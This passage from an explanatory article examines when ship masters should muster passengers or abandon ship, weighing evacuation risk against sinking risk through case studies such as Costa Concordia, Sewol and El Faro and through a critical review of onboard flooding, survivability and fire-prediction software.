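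Ship motion has had less study. *Modeling pedestrian evacuation movement in a swaying ship* (Chen, Ma and Lo, 2015) simulated 60 passengers whose steps responded to the movement of the deck. Swaying pushed people sideways in open areas, but the last person reached the assembly point only slightly later than on a still ship, because most of the route was a narrow passage where walls and chairs stopped people from drifting. A simulation of 60 people on one layout is too limited to support a general figure for how much swaying slows evacuation.

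Even good evacuation models have wide error margins. Canada's 2012 submission to the IMO, *The SAFEGUARD validation data set and recommendations for updating MSC.1/Circ.1238*, proposed accepting a model if its predicted total muster time came within 15% of the time measured in a cruise ship trial and 45% of the time measured in a ferry trial with less certain data. Three commercial models passed. Even in a drill with no fire, a 15% margin on a 29-minute muster allows an error of more than four minutes either way.

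Part of the problem is that researchers disagree about how crowds move, even on land. In *Evacuation Dynamics*, Schadschneider, Klingsch and colleagues (2008) compared published values for the density at which a crowd stops moving and found a range from 3.8 to 10 people per square metre. They judged the data for complex cases such as ships to be even worse.

### Why the muster can come early

Crews can muster passengers and later send them back, and CORDIS notes that passengers also assemble for security alerts and when someone falls overboard. According to Chen and colleagues, assembling passengers before deciding whether to abandon ship lets everyone leave immediately if they have to. Otherwise, it makes the emergency easier for the crew to deal with because passengers are out of the way.

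An early muster also makes waiting safer. Suppose the ship will last between one and three hours, and that people need 30 minutes to muster and another 30 to embark and launch. If they are still in their cabins, evacuation will take an hour, which is all the time available in the worst case, so the master has to start at once. If they have already mustered, the master can wait 30 minutes to see whether the pumps are coping. Mustering early also reduces the likely number of deaths in a late evacuation, which determines whether waiting is worthwhile.

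An early order to abandon ship has the opposite effect. In the example with 1,000 people, it gives up the 80% chance that nobody needs to leave.

There is only weak evidence that sounding the alarm causes panic, though a master might hesitate for fear of it. Schadschneider and colleagues found that the public often blames panic for crowd disasters, while expert investigations often conclude that there was none, or that it resulted from something else, such as exits that were too small. A muster does occupy crew members who might be fighting the fire, and it may bring people out onto a cold deck, but these drawbacks are usually small compared with the time it saves later.

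### Weather, cold water and distance to rescue

The risk a in the threshold has to include every phase of an evacuation, not just the launch. The IMO is rewriting the SOLAS rules on life-saving equipment around these phases, according to the Turkish classification society Türk Loydu. The phases after the alarm and embarkation are moving the boats to a safe position, waiting for rescue and getting people out of the boats, with separate phases for people in the water. So far the work has produced functional requirements only for the phases up to embarkation, and changes to SOLAS are not expected to take effect before 2036.

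Bad weather therefore raises a at several points, because boats swing against the hull as they are lowered, passengers become seasick and exhausted, and rescuers struggle to lift them out of a swell. Cold water raises both a and b, since people may end up in it whether they leave in boats or go down with the ship. But it usually raises the threshold too. If most people still aboard would die even in warmer water, b can rise only slightly, while a can increase several times over.

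| Illustrative conditions | Risk in evacuation (a) | Risk if aboard when the ship is lost (b) | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered water, rescue boats alongside | 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% |
| The reference case | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| Storm, cold water, rescue hours away | 8% | 80% | 10% |

Distance to rescue affects both sides of the comparison. If help is six hours away instead of one, people will spend longer in the boats, which raises a, but the ship also has to survive for longer, which raises p. A longer distance can therefore favour staying on a ship that is stable and leaving one that is slowly getting worse.

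Sometimes the ship can reach a quay, where people can walk off. CORDIS reports that in a review of 135 passenger ship accidents from 1999 to 2009, 55% of abandonments took place in port and 45% at sea. Abandonments after fires were split evenly between the two. Most abandonments after groundings took place at sea, while people usually disembarked at a berth after collisions. Even in port, about a third of disembarkations probably happened in hazardous conditions. But when a port is close and the ship can still move, the master should compare using the lifeboats with heading for the quay, as well as with staying aboard at sea.

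### Ships designed to bring people home

The "safe return to port" rules, which apply to large passenger ships built since July 2010, require a ship to be able to return to port only if the damage is limited. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Safe Return to Port* (2023) explains this limit, called the casualty threshold. For flooding, it is the loss of any single watertight compartment. For fire, it is the loss of the space where the fire started, up to the nearest fire-resistant boundary. If that space has no fixed extinguishing system, the threshold also includes the loss of the neighbouring spaces.

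After damage within these limits, the design should allow the crew to restore propulsion and steering within an hour and services in the safe areas within two. For voyages longer than 12 hours, each person should have at least two square metres in the safe areas. Every safe area also needs access to the lifeboats and other life-saving equipment, in case things get worse.

The design lowers p in the formula. If it reduced the chance of losing the ship from 4% to 1%, the right choice in the reference case would change from leaving to staying. It also makes waiting safer and more bearable. But the master can rely on these benefits only after confirming that the damage is within the limits, which may be difficult while the fire is burning.

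If a fire destroys a whole main vertical zone, certain systems must keep working in the rest of the ship for at least three hours to support an orderly evacuation. The 30-minute limit for launching the boats still applies, as the Bahamas Maritime Authority points out, and the requirement does not guarantee that the ship will stay afloat for three hours. In its *Proposal for further consideration of outstanding matters related to survivability* (2016), the International Transport Workers' Federation, which represents seafarers, reported some confusion about the three-hour requirements. A ship with two flooded compartments has exceeded the threshold and need not be able to return to port, but it could remain stable for days or capsize within the hour. The master cannot tell which from the design rule and needs an assessment of the actual damage.

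The rules also depend on people. Designers should minimise manual work, but they may rely on crew members to restore some systems. The Bahamas Maritime Authority also requires drills at least every three months. A ship with a much smaller crew would need to automate more of these tasks, or its chance of survival would be lower than expected from its design.

### Facts and value judgements

The chance of losing the ship and the death rates in an early or late evacuation are matters of fact. They may be very hard to estimate, but better evidence can show which estimate is closer, and software may help. Existing rules can also rest on the wrong evidence. CORDIS reports that groundings account for more than 70% of the flooding risk, whereas the SOLAS rules have been based on collisions alone as the main threat to a damaged ship's stability.

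In the reference case, at a threshold of exactly 2%, evacuating 1,000 people would cause 10 expected deaths. Staying carries a 98% chance that nobody dies and a 2% chance that 500 people do, which is also 10 expected deaths. The formula treats the two options as equally good, but a master might weigh the deaths differently and prefer one of them.

Someone who thinks a disaster with hundreds of deaths is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents would leave earlier. Counting each death in a mass disaster twice would lower the threshold from 2% to 1%. Someone who cares most about the chance of bringing everyone home alive would stay longer. One argument against giving disasters extra weight is that each passenger's own risk of dying is 1% either way, so a passenger who thinks only of surviving has no reason to accept a more dangerous evacuation to make a mass disaster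 less likely. But losing a whole ship can wipe out families and overwhelm rescuers, and a count of expected deaths leaves out those harms.

The average also doesn't show which people are most at risk. An evacuation may be most dangerous for old and disabled passengers, while a fire may be most dangerous for people in the nearest cabins. An order that lowers the expected number of deaths can still raise the risk for some of the people who must obey it, and measurements of the ship can't determine whether that is fair.

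People have already built some of these judgements into technical standards, such as that 60 minutes is acceptable for a ferry and that a 25% margin is enough. Galea and colleagues note that the previous IMO guidelines used the 95th percentile of repeated simulations to assess a ship, which meant accepting that about one run in 20 would be slower.

In an emergency, a master can weigh a small chance of 500 deaths against a probable 10 deaths without putting numbers on the judgement. Software that recommends when to leave needs those numbers, so someone has to set them before the ship sails.

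## How well have masters made this decision?

Many ships carry a recorder that stores instrument readings and conversations on the bridge, so investigation reports show what masters knew and did, sometimes to the second. An evacuation can go wrong because the master lacks information, judges it badly, fails to tell the people who need to know, or gives a sound order that the crew cannot carry out. A better estimate of the ship's chances would supply missing information. It would improve the master's judgement only if the master believed it, and it would do little to help the master communicate or the crew carry out orders.

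### Costa Concordia: good reports and a late order

On 13 January 2012 the cruise ship Costa Concordia, with 4,229 people aboard, hit rocks off the Italian island of Giglio after its master steered too close to the shore. Thirty-two people died. The times below come from the Italian Marine Casualties Investigative Body's *Report on the safety technical investigation*.

| Time | Minutes after impact | What the bridge knows | What the master and crew do |
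|---|---|---|---|
| 21:45 | 0 | The ship has hit rocks and loses power within a minute | The master orders the crew to close the watertight doors |
| 21:51 | 6 | Water is entering two adjacent compartments | Three minutes later, an announcement tells passengers that there is a blackout and the situation is under control |
| 22:01 | 16 | Three adjacent compartments have flooded | At 22:07 the ship tells the coastguard only about the blackout |
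| 22:12 | 27 | The ship is drifting without propulsion or steering | An announcement sends passengers to the lounges |
| 22:30 | 45 | Water has reached the deck above the watertight compartments, and the chief engineer suggests abandoning ship | Some passengers climb into lifeboats on their own initiative |
| 22:33 | 48 | The list is growing | The general emergency alarm sounds, and an announcement then sends passengers to their muster stations |
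| 22:48 | 63 | The list is between 11 and 15 degrees, depending on the reading | Two officers ask the master for the abandon-ship signal, but he waits for an anchor to hold |
| 22:54 | 69 | The ship has been aground since about 22:40 | The second-in-command announces the order to abandon ship |
| 23:11 | 86 | The list is about 30 degrees | Boats are taking passengers ashore, and the master leaves the bridge about nine minutes later |

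A lack of information was not the main problem. The ship could survive the flooding of two adjacent compartments, and 16 minutes after the impact the master knew that three had flooded. The engineers sent accurate updates throughout, and the investigators praised them for it. The master made poor use of those updates, partly because he did not know which machinery was in the flooded compartments. The investigators nevertheless ruled out a lack of competence as a cause, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

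The master told a prosecutor that he would never have evacuated 4,000 people until he was sure the ship would sink. That puts his threshold for abandoning ship at close to a 100% chance of sinking, compared with 2% in the reference case in the previous section. The stability software was little help, because it worked only intermittently after the blackout and could not calculate the remaining stability of a flooding ship. An accurate forecast that the list would reach 30 degrees by 23:11 might have persuaded him to leave, but he also resisted pressure from his own officers, and he could have called a muster without a forecast.

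The master also told too few people the truth. The rescue centre in Livorno first heard of trouble from the police, who had heard from a passenger's mother. When he spoke to his company, the master played down the damage until about 22:27. The company's crisis coordinator, who trusted him, later said that he had never thought of urging the master to abandon ship. The court's experts thought the coordinator should have done so promptly, according to DW's *Report spreads shipwreck blame*.

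A perfect estimate would not have prevented the other failures. Of the 52 crew members assigned to run the lifeboats, 18 had no valid certificate for the job. The crew came from 38 countries, and some did not fully understand Italian, their official working language. The cruise director sent passengers back from the muster stations to the lounges, and nobody counted people into the boats. Even so, the crew launched 23 of the 26 lifeboats, and about two-thirds of the people aboard left in the ship's own survival craft.

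The Marine Casualties Investigative Body argues that everyone could have survived if the alarm had sounded at 22:03 and the order to abandon ship had followed at 22:39. That would have allowed 36 minutes for the muster and 33 for leaving before the list reached 30 degrees. This seems optimistic on the investigators' own figures, because the ship passed the lifeboats' limit of 20 degrees at about 23:00, so the crew would have had about 20 minutes within the limit. But with everyone already at the boats, the master could have given the order sooner, so most of the benefit in this reconstruction comes from the early alarm.

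### Sewol: an instruction to stay

The South Korean ferry Sewol capsized on 16 April 2014, killing 304 of the 476 people aboard. Most of the dead were high-school students. The capsize began with a steering failure and a shift of cargo, according to The Maritime Executive's *Safety Panel Rules That Sewol Sinking Started With a Steering Failure* (2025).

According to Professional Mariner's timeline, a student rang an emergency number at 08:52 and said he thought the ferry was sinking. The ship sent a distress signal three minutes later. At 09:00 an announcement told passengers to put on lifejackets and stay in their rooms, and the crew repeated it several times. By 09:11 the ferry was listing 45 degrees. The captain never ordered an evacuation, and by the time a crew member did, it was too late.

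The Sewol's captain and crew knew enough to act. The Asia Business Daily reported that a Korean maritime tribunal found they had recognised the risk of sinking and asked the coastguard for rescue, but had made no plan to get passengers out before being rescued themselves. Each minute of waiting made the cabins harder to leave. Keeping people still on a steeply sloping deck can be justified, because a fall can break bones, but only if the ship stops listing.

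Passengers heard the announcements and obeyed them. A student testified that she and her classmates stayed put until the cabin door was above their heads, according to The Week's *South Korea ferry verdict*. Meanwhile, the master left early. Asia News Network's *2014 Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea left scars that never healed* cites news reports that fishing boats and other commercial vessels rescued more than half of the 172 survivors.

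Even a correct instruction at the first opportunity would probably not have saved everyone. Evacuation researchers at the University of Greenwich estimated soon afterwards that people had about 17 minutes, perhaps more, before movement became almost impossible. They thought it unlikely that all 476 people could have reached the assembly points in that time, though considerably more could have. The muster in the cruise ship trial, with more passengers but in calm conditions, took almost half an hour. On a ferry that capsizes this fast, a crew that investigates before calling a muster may use up all the available time.

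A better estimate of how fast the list would grow could have shown that staying in the cabins was dangerous. But somebody would still have had to reverse the instruction to stay and open the way to the deck, and the people responsible for that were saving themselves.

### El Faro: old weather data

The 40-year-old cargo ship El Faro sailed into Hurricane Joaquin near the Bahamas and sank on 1 October 2015. All 33 people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its report, *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro*, in 2017.

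*El Faro*'s captain, Michael Davidson, relied on outdated information from weather software. The ship's officers did not know about the software's six-hour lag, according to Simpson's *El Faro captain ignored storm reports before sinking*. The NTSB's chairman said Davidson had a "mental model" that put the hurricane in one place, according to Professional Mariner's *NTSB’s El Faro findings emphasize captain’s errors as risk increased*.

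The software was only partly responsible for misleading the captain. The NTSB told the US Senate that it could have supplied current forecasts on request, but nobody aboard asked for any. The crew also had satellite radio, a weather channel and coastguard broadcasts, which the board concluded were enough for informed decisions. The captain did not change course even though, according to Ships & Ports, officers telephoned his quarters three times to say that the ship was heading into the storm.

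According to the same account, the ship was listing and taking on water shortly before 06:00 on the last morning. It lost propulsion at 06:16, Davidson ordered the crew to abandon ship at 07:29, and the bridge recording ended ten minutes later. The NTSB included his late decision to muster the crew in the probable cause of the deaths, along with his failure to avoid the hurricane and to use the latest weather information.

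It is less clear that an earlier abandonment would have saved anyone. The ship's liferafts and open lifeboats met the rules but were ineffective in a hurricane, according to ISHN's *Poor decisions, lax safety oversight led to sinking*. Leaving the ship may have been almost as risky as going down with it. An earlier muster would still have given the crew time to put on protective clothing and prepare the rafts, but the decisions most likely to save them were about the ship's course and came hours earlier.

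Better information might have prevented this loss altogether. The NTSB's chairman thought so too, and said the crew needed to know more about the state of the hatches, how to manage the flooding, and the ship's weaknesses under a sustained list. But an up-to-date forecast would have helped only if it had reached Davidson without his asking for it and he had given it more weight than he gave his officers.

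### Viking Sky: lifeboats left in place

On the afternoon of 23 March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky lost power in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,374 people aboard. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) attributes the blackout to too little lubricating oil in the tanks of the running generators, combined with the ship's pitching and rolling.

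The captain of the Viking Sky broadcast a mayday, dropped both anchors and sounded the alarm to muster everyone, according to Seatrade Cruise News. The anchors did not hold, and while the ship drifted towards the shore, engineers moved lubricating oil into three engines and eventually restarted them. It took 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors running, according to The Maritime Executive's *Report contends Viking Sky was non compliant and should not have sailed*. By then the ship had come within about its own length of running aground.

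Nobody launched the Viking Sky's lifeboats. Helicopters lifted off more than 400 passengers, and the airlift continued until the next morning, according to the *Assessment of the Viking Sky Incident* by Norway's civil protection directorate (DSB). About 900 people stayed aboard and reached port with the ship, many of them injured.

The decision was a close call at the time, though the good outcome makes it look obviously right. A forum post by JDincalif, in *Viking Sky March 2019 final report on loss of propulsion*, quotes the investigators' finding that if the ship had not regained propulsion, it would have grounded before the first helicopter and the first tug arrived. So for those 39 minutes, the alternative to the lifeboats was to rely on the engineers and the anchors.

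On the previous section's illustrative storm figures, leaving is safer once the chance of losing the ship exceeds 10%. A ship drifting towards rocks with its anchors dragging may well have been past that point. Staying was the better choice only if the boats were much more dangerous than those figures assume, if a grounding would have killed far fewer people, or if the engines had a good chance of restarting soon. It is plausible that the boats were that dangerous, because the wind driving the ship ashore would have driven them the same way. OnTheJourney, a passenger writing on the same forum, thought the conditions ruled out the lifeboats, but that is not an investigator's finding.

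A better estimate would have helped more in this case than in any of the others. The captain had sounded the alarm and the crew had mustered the passengers, so the remaining questions were mainly factual, such as how soon the engines would restart and how fast the ship was drifting.

### Yachts that outlasted their crews

Leaving too early is harder to document on large ships, but yacht racing has a well-known example. In August 1979 a storm caught the 303 boats in the Fastnet race off Ireland. Crews abandoned 24 boats and five boats sank, according to Yachting Monthly, so at least 19 crews left a boat that stayed afloat. Rescuers saved 136 sailors and 15 people died.

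These totals do not show how many of the 15 would have lived if they had stayed aboard, or that all 19 crews were wrong to leave. At least 18 boats rolled through a full circle, and five stayed upside down for between 30 seconds and five minutes, according to *Learning the lessons*. A crew that has just been through that has good reason to doubt the boat will survive another wave. Leaving by helicopter may also be much safer than leaving in a liferaft.

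Fear can still make people abandon ship too soon. One survivor told Yachting Monthly that as fear spread through his crew, most of them wanted to get into the liferaft. He refused while the yacht was still afloat, and they worked to limit the damage instead. He was almost certain they later lost the raft.

The RNLI, the British and Irish lifeboat charity, says sailors are now advised not to abandon their boat until sinking is inevitable. The master of Costa Concordia followed much the same rule, with terrible results. The rule suits a yacht because a handful of people on deck can get into a raft in a minute or two, so they lose little by waiting. Thousands of people cannot leave a cruise ship that quickly.

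Abandoning early can be the right decision, even on a yacht. Crews abandoned three flooding yachts during or after the 2024 Newport Bermuda Race. Everyone survived unhurt and all three boats later sank, according to US Sailing's *Gunga Din Inquiry Report* (2025).

### Why the order comes late

Masters are often reluctant to accept that they are losing the ship. At 22:45, when Costa Concordia was already aground and had no propulsion or steering, its master told the rescue centre that he was trying to manoeuvre it to the shore. The Marine Casualties Investigative Body concluded that he had wanted to save the vessel as well as the passengers. He knew the procedure. In a fire drill a month earlier, he had sounded the general alarm as soon as passengers were in danger, and ordered them to abandon ship 25 minutes later when the hotel director confirmed that the living spaces were clear. He may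 have found the order easy to give in the drill because an unnecessary order would have done no harm.

The law can add to this reluctance. The investigators cite Article 303 of the Italian navigation code, under which a master may not order abandonment before consulting the deck officers and trying everything that seamanship suggests to save the ship. A cautious master could read that as a duty to wait. But the article does not restrict the muster, and on Costa Concordia the delay in mustering did more harm than the delay in ordering abandonment.

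Fear of causing panic is harder to prove. On Costa Concordia, the master wanted the order to be announced as "Let passengers on shore" instead of "abandon ship". Earlier announcements had reassured people, as the company's checklist for a blackout called for. This fits a fear of panic, but it also fits a belief that the ship would survive. If he hoped to keep people calm, he failed. Passengers boarded lifeboats without orders, and several said afterwards that a practical drill before the accident would have reduced the chaos. Fewer than half of the passengers had taken part in one on that cruise.

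Commercial pressure is more evident before these accidents than during the decision to abandon ship. Police and prosecutors said overloading contributed to the Sewol's capsize, and ISHN reported that the NTSB blamed El Faro's operator for poor oversight and inadequate safety management. Costa Concordia's company failed to press the master to evacuate, but it did not pressure him to keep people aboard. A master may worry about the cost of an unnecessary evacuation without anyone mentioning it, but the recordings are unlikely to show this.

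Self-preservation explains why crews desert passengers better than it explains why masters order abandonment late. A frightened master thinking only of himself has good reason to leave early, and the masters of Costa Concordia and Sewol did leave while passengers were still aboard. Desertion harms how the evacuation is carried out, because the people who should count passengers, open doors and launch boats are gone. Even on Sewol, some crew members stayed to help, and they were among the dead.

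El Faro's crew did not know enough about the flooding because reports from below decks were poor. On Costa Concordia the reports were accurate but carried too little weight in the decision. Its bridge officers had watched the ship approach the rocks without challenging the master. El Faro's junior officers suggested a different course, but the master, Davidson, dismissed the idea. In both cases someone junior understood the danger better than the master.

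Exhaustion makes masters' decisions worse. A US Coast Guard board found that anxiety, fatigue and the ship's motion had degraded the decisions of El Faro's crew, according to FreightWaves' *USCG report blames El Faro sinking on vessel captain, crew and owner* (2017). The Italian investigators found no sign of fatigue on Costa Concordia, where the sea was manageable and the master had been on the bridge for about ten minutes when the ship hit the rocks.

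### Survival in 18 disasters

A few famous wrecks cannot show how captains and crews usually behave. Elinder and Erixson (2012) assembled data on more than 15,000 people in 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011 for *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*. Most of the disasters came from an almanac's list of notable shipwrecks. Each ship carried at least 100 people, of whom at least 5% survived and at least 5% died. The main analysis excludes the Titanic and the Lusitania, because earlier research had concentrated on them, and covers about 11,000 people on the other 16 ships. It compares people on the same ship, so that differences in weather or damage between wrecks do not distort the result.

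Elinder and Erixson found that crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers. Ship by ship, the crew had a clear advantage in nine of the 18 disasters, and there was no clear difference in the other nine. Captains also survived more often than passengers, and only nine of 16 went down with their ships. Women survived at about half the rate of men, 17.9% against 34.6%, and children appear to have had the lowest survival rate. Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes behaviour in these disasters.

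The survival rates do not fully support that conclusion. Elinder and Erixson reason that a crew who helped passengers first would die at a higher rate than the passengers. But crew members know the ship, hear about the danger early and are more likely to be awake and near the deck. Some must also leave with the first passengers to operate the lifeboats. A dutiful crew could therefore survive at a higher rate than passengers, although these advantages may not explain a gap of nearly 19 percentage points.

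Captains gave the order "women and children first" on five of the 18 ships, and it seems to have made a difference. In the regression that tests all the hypotheses together, described in the study as the most reliable, the order improved women's survival relative to men's by 9.6 percentage points. When the order was tested separately, the effect was only 1.9 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is fragile because the main sample contains just three ships with the order, but the result becomes stronger when the Titanic and the Lusitania are included. It suggests that people will follow a clear order even when obeying puts them in greater danger, as passengers on the Sewol did when the order was wrong.

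The study does not measure whether captains gave the order to abandon ship at the right time. How fast a ship sank made no difference to how women fared relative to men, but that finding concerns who got a place in the boats. Thirteen of the 18 disasters also happened before 1935, when equipment and training were different.

### Decisions that leave no report

That study's selection rules show how the record leaves out good decisions. They would exclude Viking Sky because nobody died, Costa Concordia because fewer than 1% of the people aboard died, and El Faro because it had too few people aboard and no survivors. Of the five cases described here, only the Sewol meets the study's requirements for size, deaths and survivors.

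Official investigations are less restrictive, but they too follow accidents. A master who musters everyone for a small fire and sends them back an hour later may leave only an entry in the logbook. Accident cases can show how decisions fail, but nobody can say what share of masters decide badly without knowing how often emergencies end that way.

The missing cases also affect what masters learn. Most ships that take on some water do not sink, so a master who waits for certainty before abandoning ship will usually turn out to be right and may come to trust the habit. The habit fails only in the rare case where the flooding gets out of control.

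Hindsight makes the right moment to abandon ship look clearer than it was. According to Seatrade Cruise News, one report on Costa Concordia found that the order to abandon ship came 43 minutes too late, which implies that it should have come at about 22:11. The Italian investigators' reconstruction puts the right time at 22:39. Two groups of experts who had the recordings therefore differ by almost half an hour about a decision that the master had to make with less information. The investigators also knew that the breach was 53 metres long, which nobody discovered until days later. The case against the late muster is much stronger because it rests on what the master had heard by 22:01.

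Careful investigators can limit the problem by judging each decision separately. In *Captain's Decision-making and Actions*, a presentation to the NTSB, Kucharski (2017) judged El Faro's departure from port reasonable because the risk was low and the captain still had other options, and criticised only what he did later. Fear of punishment makes such distinctions harder to draw, because witnesses have less reason to be frank. Kee, Jun and colleagues, who warn of a culture of blame, report that South Korea brought criminal charges against 399 people over the Sewol and had imprisoned 154 of them by October 2014.

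Luck also affects how bad a decision looks. After the impact, Costa Concordia drifted back to Giglio because its rudder had jammed to starboard and the wind was blowing towards the island, and it came to rest a short distance from a harbour. The Marine Casualties Investigative Body believes that if the master had kept the rudder amidships for a few seconds longer, the ship would have continued north, with more serious consequences. The same late order to abandon ship could then have killed far more than the 32 people who died.

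## What can an algorithm calculate during an emergency?

Within 16 minutes the master of Costa Concordia knew that three compartments had flooded, but nobody aboard could calculate how long the ship would stay upright. Software can now attempt that calculation while the water is still rising. It has to detect the water or fire, work out the damage, predict what will happen to the ship, estimate how long people need to leave, and compare that with the time available. Each step depends on earlier results, so an early error can affect the final comparison.

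### Detecting water and sizing the hole

IMO rules require flooding sensors on modern passenger ships. Most of these sensors measure the depth of water in a compartment. Fitting them to an older ship is complicated and expensive, so many crews still rely on someone going below to look.

A hole below the waterline is usually out of sight, and software has to infer its size from how fast the water rises. NAPA Emergency Computer, a flooding system from the Finnish company NAPA, works this way, according to the thesis *Reliability assessment of breach size estimation in a damaged passenger ship*. The calculation depends on the standard formula for flow through an underwater opening, which Braidotti, Prpić-Oršić and colleagues (2024), in *A Consolidated Linearised Progressive Flooding Simulation Method for Onboard Decision Support*, also use:

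Q = C × A × √(2gh)

Q is the flow in cubic metres per second, A is the area of the hole, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and h is the difference in water level between the two sides. C, the discharge coefficient, allows for losses at the edges of the hole. Doubling the area doubles the flow, while doubling the height difference increases it by only 41%. If the software has the floor area of the room and the rate at which the level is rising, it can calculate Q and then solve for A.

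According to the thesis on breach size, errors in the measured rise come from waves on the floodwater and from the gauge itself. Where the gauges are placed also matters, because the software cannot detect water until it reaches one. Another thesis, *Effect of flooding sensor arrangement on automatic breach assessment for damaged passenger ships*, examines that problem. In *Risk based sensor fused detection of flooding casualties for emergency response*, Karolius (2020) combines several kinds of sensor evidence to locate the damage and determine its extent.

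An algorithm can also estimate the hole from the collision that made it. Mauro, Conti and Vassalos (2023) simulated collisions in advance and used the results to build three kinds of fast model, which differ in accuracy and calculation time: regression formulas, neural networks and decision trees. *A hybrid deep learning method for the real-time prediction of collision damage* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another model for the same task. Such a model could give a first estimate before water reaches a gauge, but it needs data on how the other ship struck.

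### Predicting whether the ship will float, and for how long

The traditional method, static damage stability, calculates how the ship will settle once the flooding stops. It uses the ship's weight distribution, the levels in its tanks and a list of the compartments open to the sea. It treats those compartments as lost buoyancy, meaning they no longer help to hold the ship up, and finds the position in which the buoyancy of the rest of the hull balances the ship's weight.

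It then calculates a righting lever for each angle of heel. This is the horizontal distance between the lines along which the ship's weight acts downwards and buoyancy acts upwards. A positive lever turns the ship back towards upright. If the lever is small, or positive over only a few degrees, wind or a little more water could capsize the ship.

A typical onboard program solves for the final position and about five intermediate stages, so it has little to compute. But the stages are artificial and have no times attached. An experienced master can judge from the curve how serious the damage is, but not whether the ship has 40 minutes or eight hours.

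Time-domain simulation also calculates how flooding develops over time. It needs a three-dimensional model of the ship's rooms, doors and other openings, along with data on the breach and the current water levels. At each time step, Braidotti and colleagues' program calculates how the ship floats with the water already inside, finds the new level in each flooded room, checks which openings the water has reached and calculates the flow through them. It repeats these steps until the ship settles, or until no floating position exists and the ship sinks or capsizes.

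To keep the calculation fast, Braidotti and colleagues assume that water surfaces stay flat, that air escapes freely from every room and that the ship moves slowly enough to ignore the dynamics. The first and last assumptions fail when a ship rolls in a storm. Their earlier method also treated every opening as if it were deep underwater, which could overstate the flow through a partly covered opening by half. They added a correction and compared the results with tests on scale models, including one of a cruise ship.

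Engineers have tried the time-domain approach on the design of a 125,000 gross tonnage cruise ship, simulating a gash through seven watertight compartments. The first forecast showed the ship settling safely. Within minutes, water reached more sensors, and the second forecast showed flooding continuing throughout the three hours it covered. After 2 hours 40 minutes, the software predicted that the list would eventually become dangerous but stay under five degrees for about two more hours. The first forecast of a capsize came after 4 hours 45 minutes. The simulated ship capsized after almost nine hours, at least an hour later than that forecast.

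The software produced a new three-hour forecast about every three minutes, which is fast enough for flooding this slow. A static program also predicted that the ship would be lost but gave no times, which could have led a master to rush the evacuation. All the sensors worked in this test, and the "measurements" came from a slower, more detailed simulation of the same kind. The results therefore show that the two simulations agree reasonably well, but not that either would match a real accident.

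Doors are another source of uncertainty. Closed fire doors leak, and they collapse under about 2 to 3.5 metres of water, yet in some cases closing all of them delays sinking by several hours. A large passenger ship has so many doors that the same hole can lead to thousands of different outcomes. An accurate forecast requires knowing which doors are open, and someone may open or close one after the software has made the forecast.

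### Models trained on simulated damage

Engineers run slow physics simulations of many kinds of damage beforehand, then train a model on the results to recognise which combinations of hole and ship are dangerous. During an emergency, the model only has to match the new damage to the patterns it has learned.

SafePASS, a European Union project on evacuating large passenger ships, needed a quick estimate of whether a damaged ship would survive. *Machine Learning and Case-Based Reasoning for Real-Time Onboard Prediction of the Survivability* (Louvros, Stefanidis and colleagues, 2023) describes the method developed for this, which is based on 2,518 simulated cases. The inputs are the damage's length, position, height and depth into the hull, in steps coarse enough for a crew member to judge by eye. The outputs include the ship's list and whether the ship survives. The survival model can evaluate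 40 sets of inputs a second, and the 11 versions tested were between 81% and 85% accurate.

Louvros and colleagues also used case-based reasoning, which looks up similar cases instead of learning a general rule. The program scores each stored case on how closely it resembles the new damage, giving 60% of the weight to which rooms have flooded and 40% to the damage itself. It then averages the outcomes of the closest 8%. A master can inspect those cases to see where the estimate came from, which is harder to do with a neural network.

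The survival model in a later thesis, *Machine Learning and Case-Based Reasoning for Damage Stability Decision Support* (Louvros, 2025), was 88% accurate. When it predicted survival, it was right 92% of the time, and it identified 94% of the ships that survived.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because they imply that about 80% of the test cases were survivals. A program that predicted survival every time would therefore have been about 80% accurate. The results also imply that the model predicted survival for roughly a third of the ships that failed the survival test. In the earlier example with 1,000 people, errors of this kind removed much of the benefit of waiting.

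The model calculates a probability that the ship will survive, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it predicts survival. A higher cut-off would lead to fewer wrong predictions of survival but more false alarms. Louvros considered raising it from 50% to 76% but kept 50%. This choice is one of the value judgements about early and late evacuation, although on a screen it would look like part of the calculation.

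The case-based method worked well on ships that were clearly safe, even when Louvros added errors to the inputs. It did worse on a marginal case in which the ship listed about 10 degrees. Three ways of averaging similar cases gave estimates between 1.6 and 3.9 degrees. A master needs the most help in marginal cases, and an error of six degrees matters when lifeboats can only be launched at lists of up to 20 degrees.

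Predicting the time to capsize is much harder. Louvros found that models trained to predict it performed very poorly because too few detailed simulations were available. The simulations behind the SafePASS model covered only 30 minutes, so its developers used a formula to extend the forecast beyond that, based on the survival factor, a score from 0 to 1 for the ship's chance of surviving the damage. For a ship that did not capsize in the simulation, a survival factor of 0.75 gives about 2 hours, and a factor of 1 gives more than 18. When Louvros and colleagues varied the inputs, the typical error in the survival factor was below 0.25 in 90% of cases. They called the method robust, but an error of 0.25 is enough to change the forecast from about 2 hours to more than 18.

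### Predicting smoke and heat

Passenger ships have had fire displays for about 30 years, according to *Autonomous Ships or Better Decision Making?* (Siltanen, 2020), an article by a NAPA product manager. The displays show where a fire is and whether it is growing. The crew can use them to see which stairs to avoid now, but not to predict which stairs will fill with smoke in ten minutes.

Fire engineers use two main kinds of model to predict how smoke and heat will spread. A zone model divides each room into a hot, smoky upper layer and a cooler lower one, and makes a quick but crude calculation of how thick and hot the upper layer will become. A field model divides the space into many small cells and calculates the movement of gas and heat between them, which usually takes too long for use during a fire. Both require data on what is burning, how fast it is burning, and how much air reaches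 it.

A fire forecast depends heavily on the time of ignition. Design calculations often treat a growing fire's heat output as proportional to the square of the time since it started. If a detector goes off two minutes after ignition and the software starts timing the fire from the alarm, then four minutes after the alarm the fire is six minutes old and producing more than twice as much heat as the software calculates (36 ÷ 16 = 2.25). An open door can make the forecast even less accurate by supplying air and letting smoke into the stairs.

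### Locating people and simulating their movement

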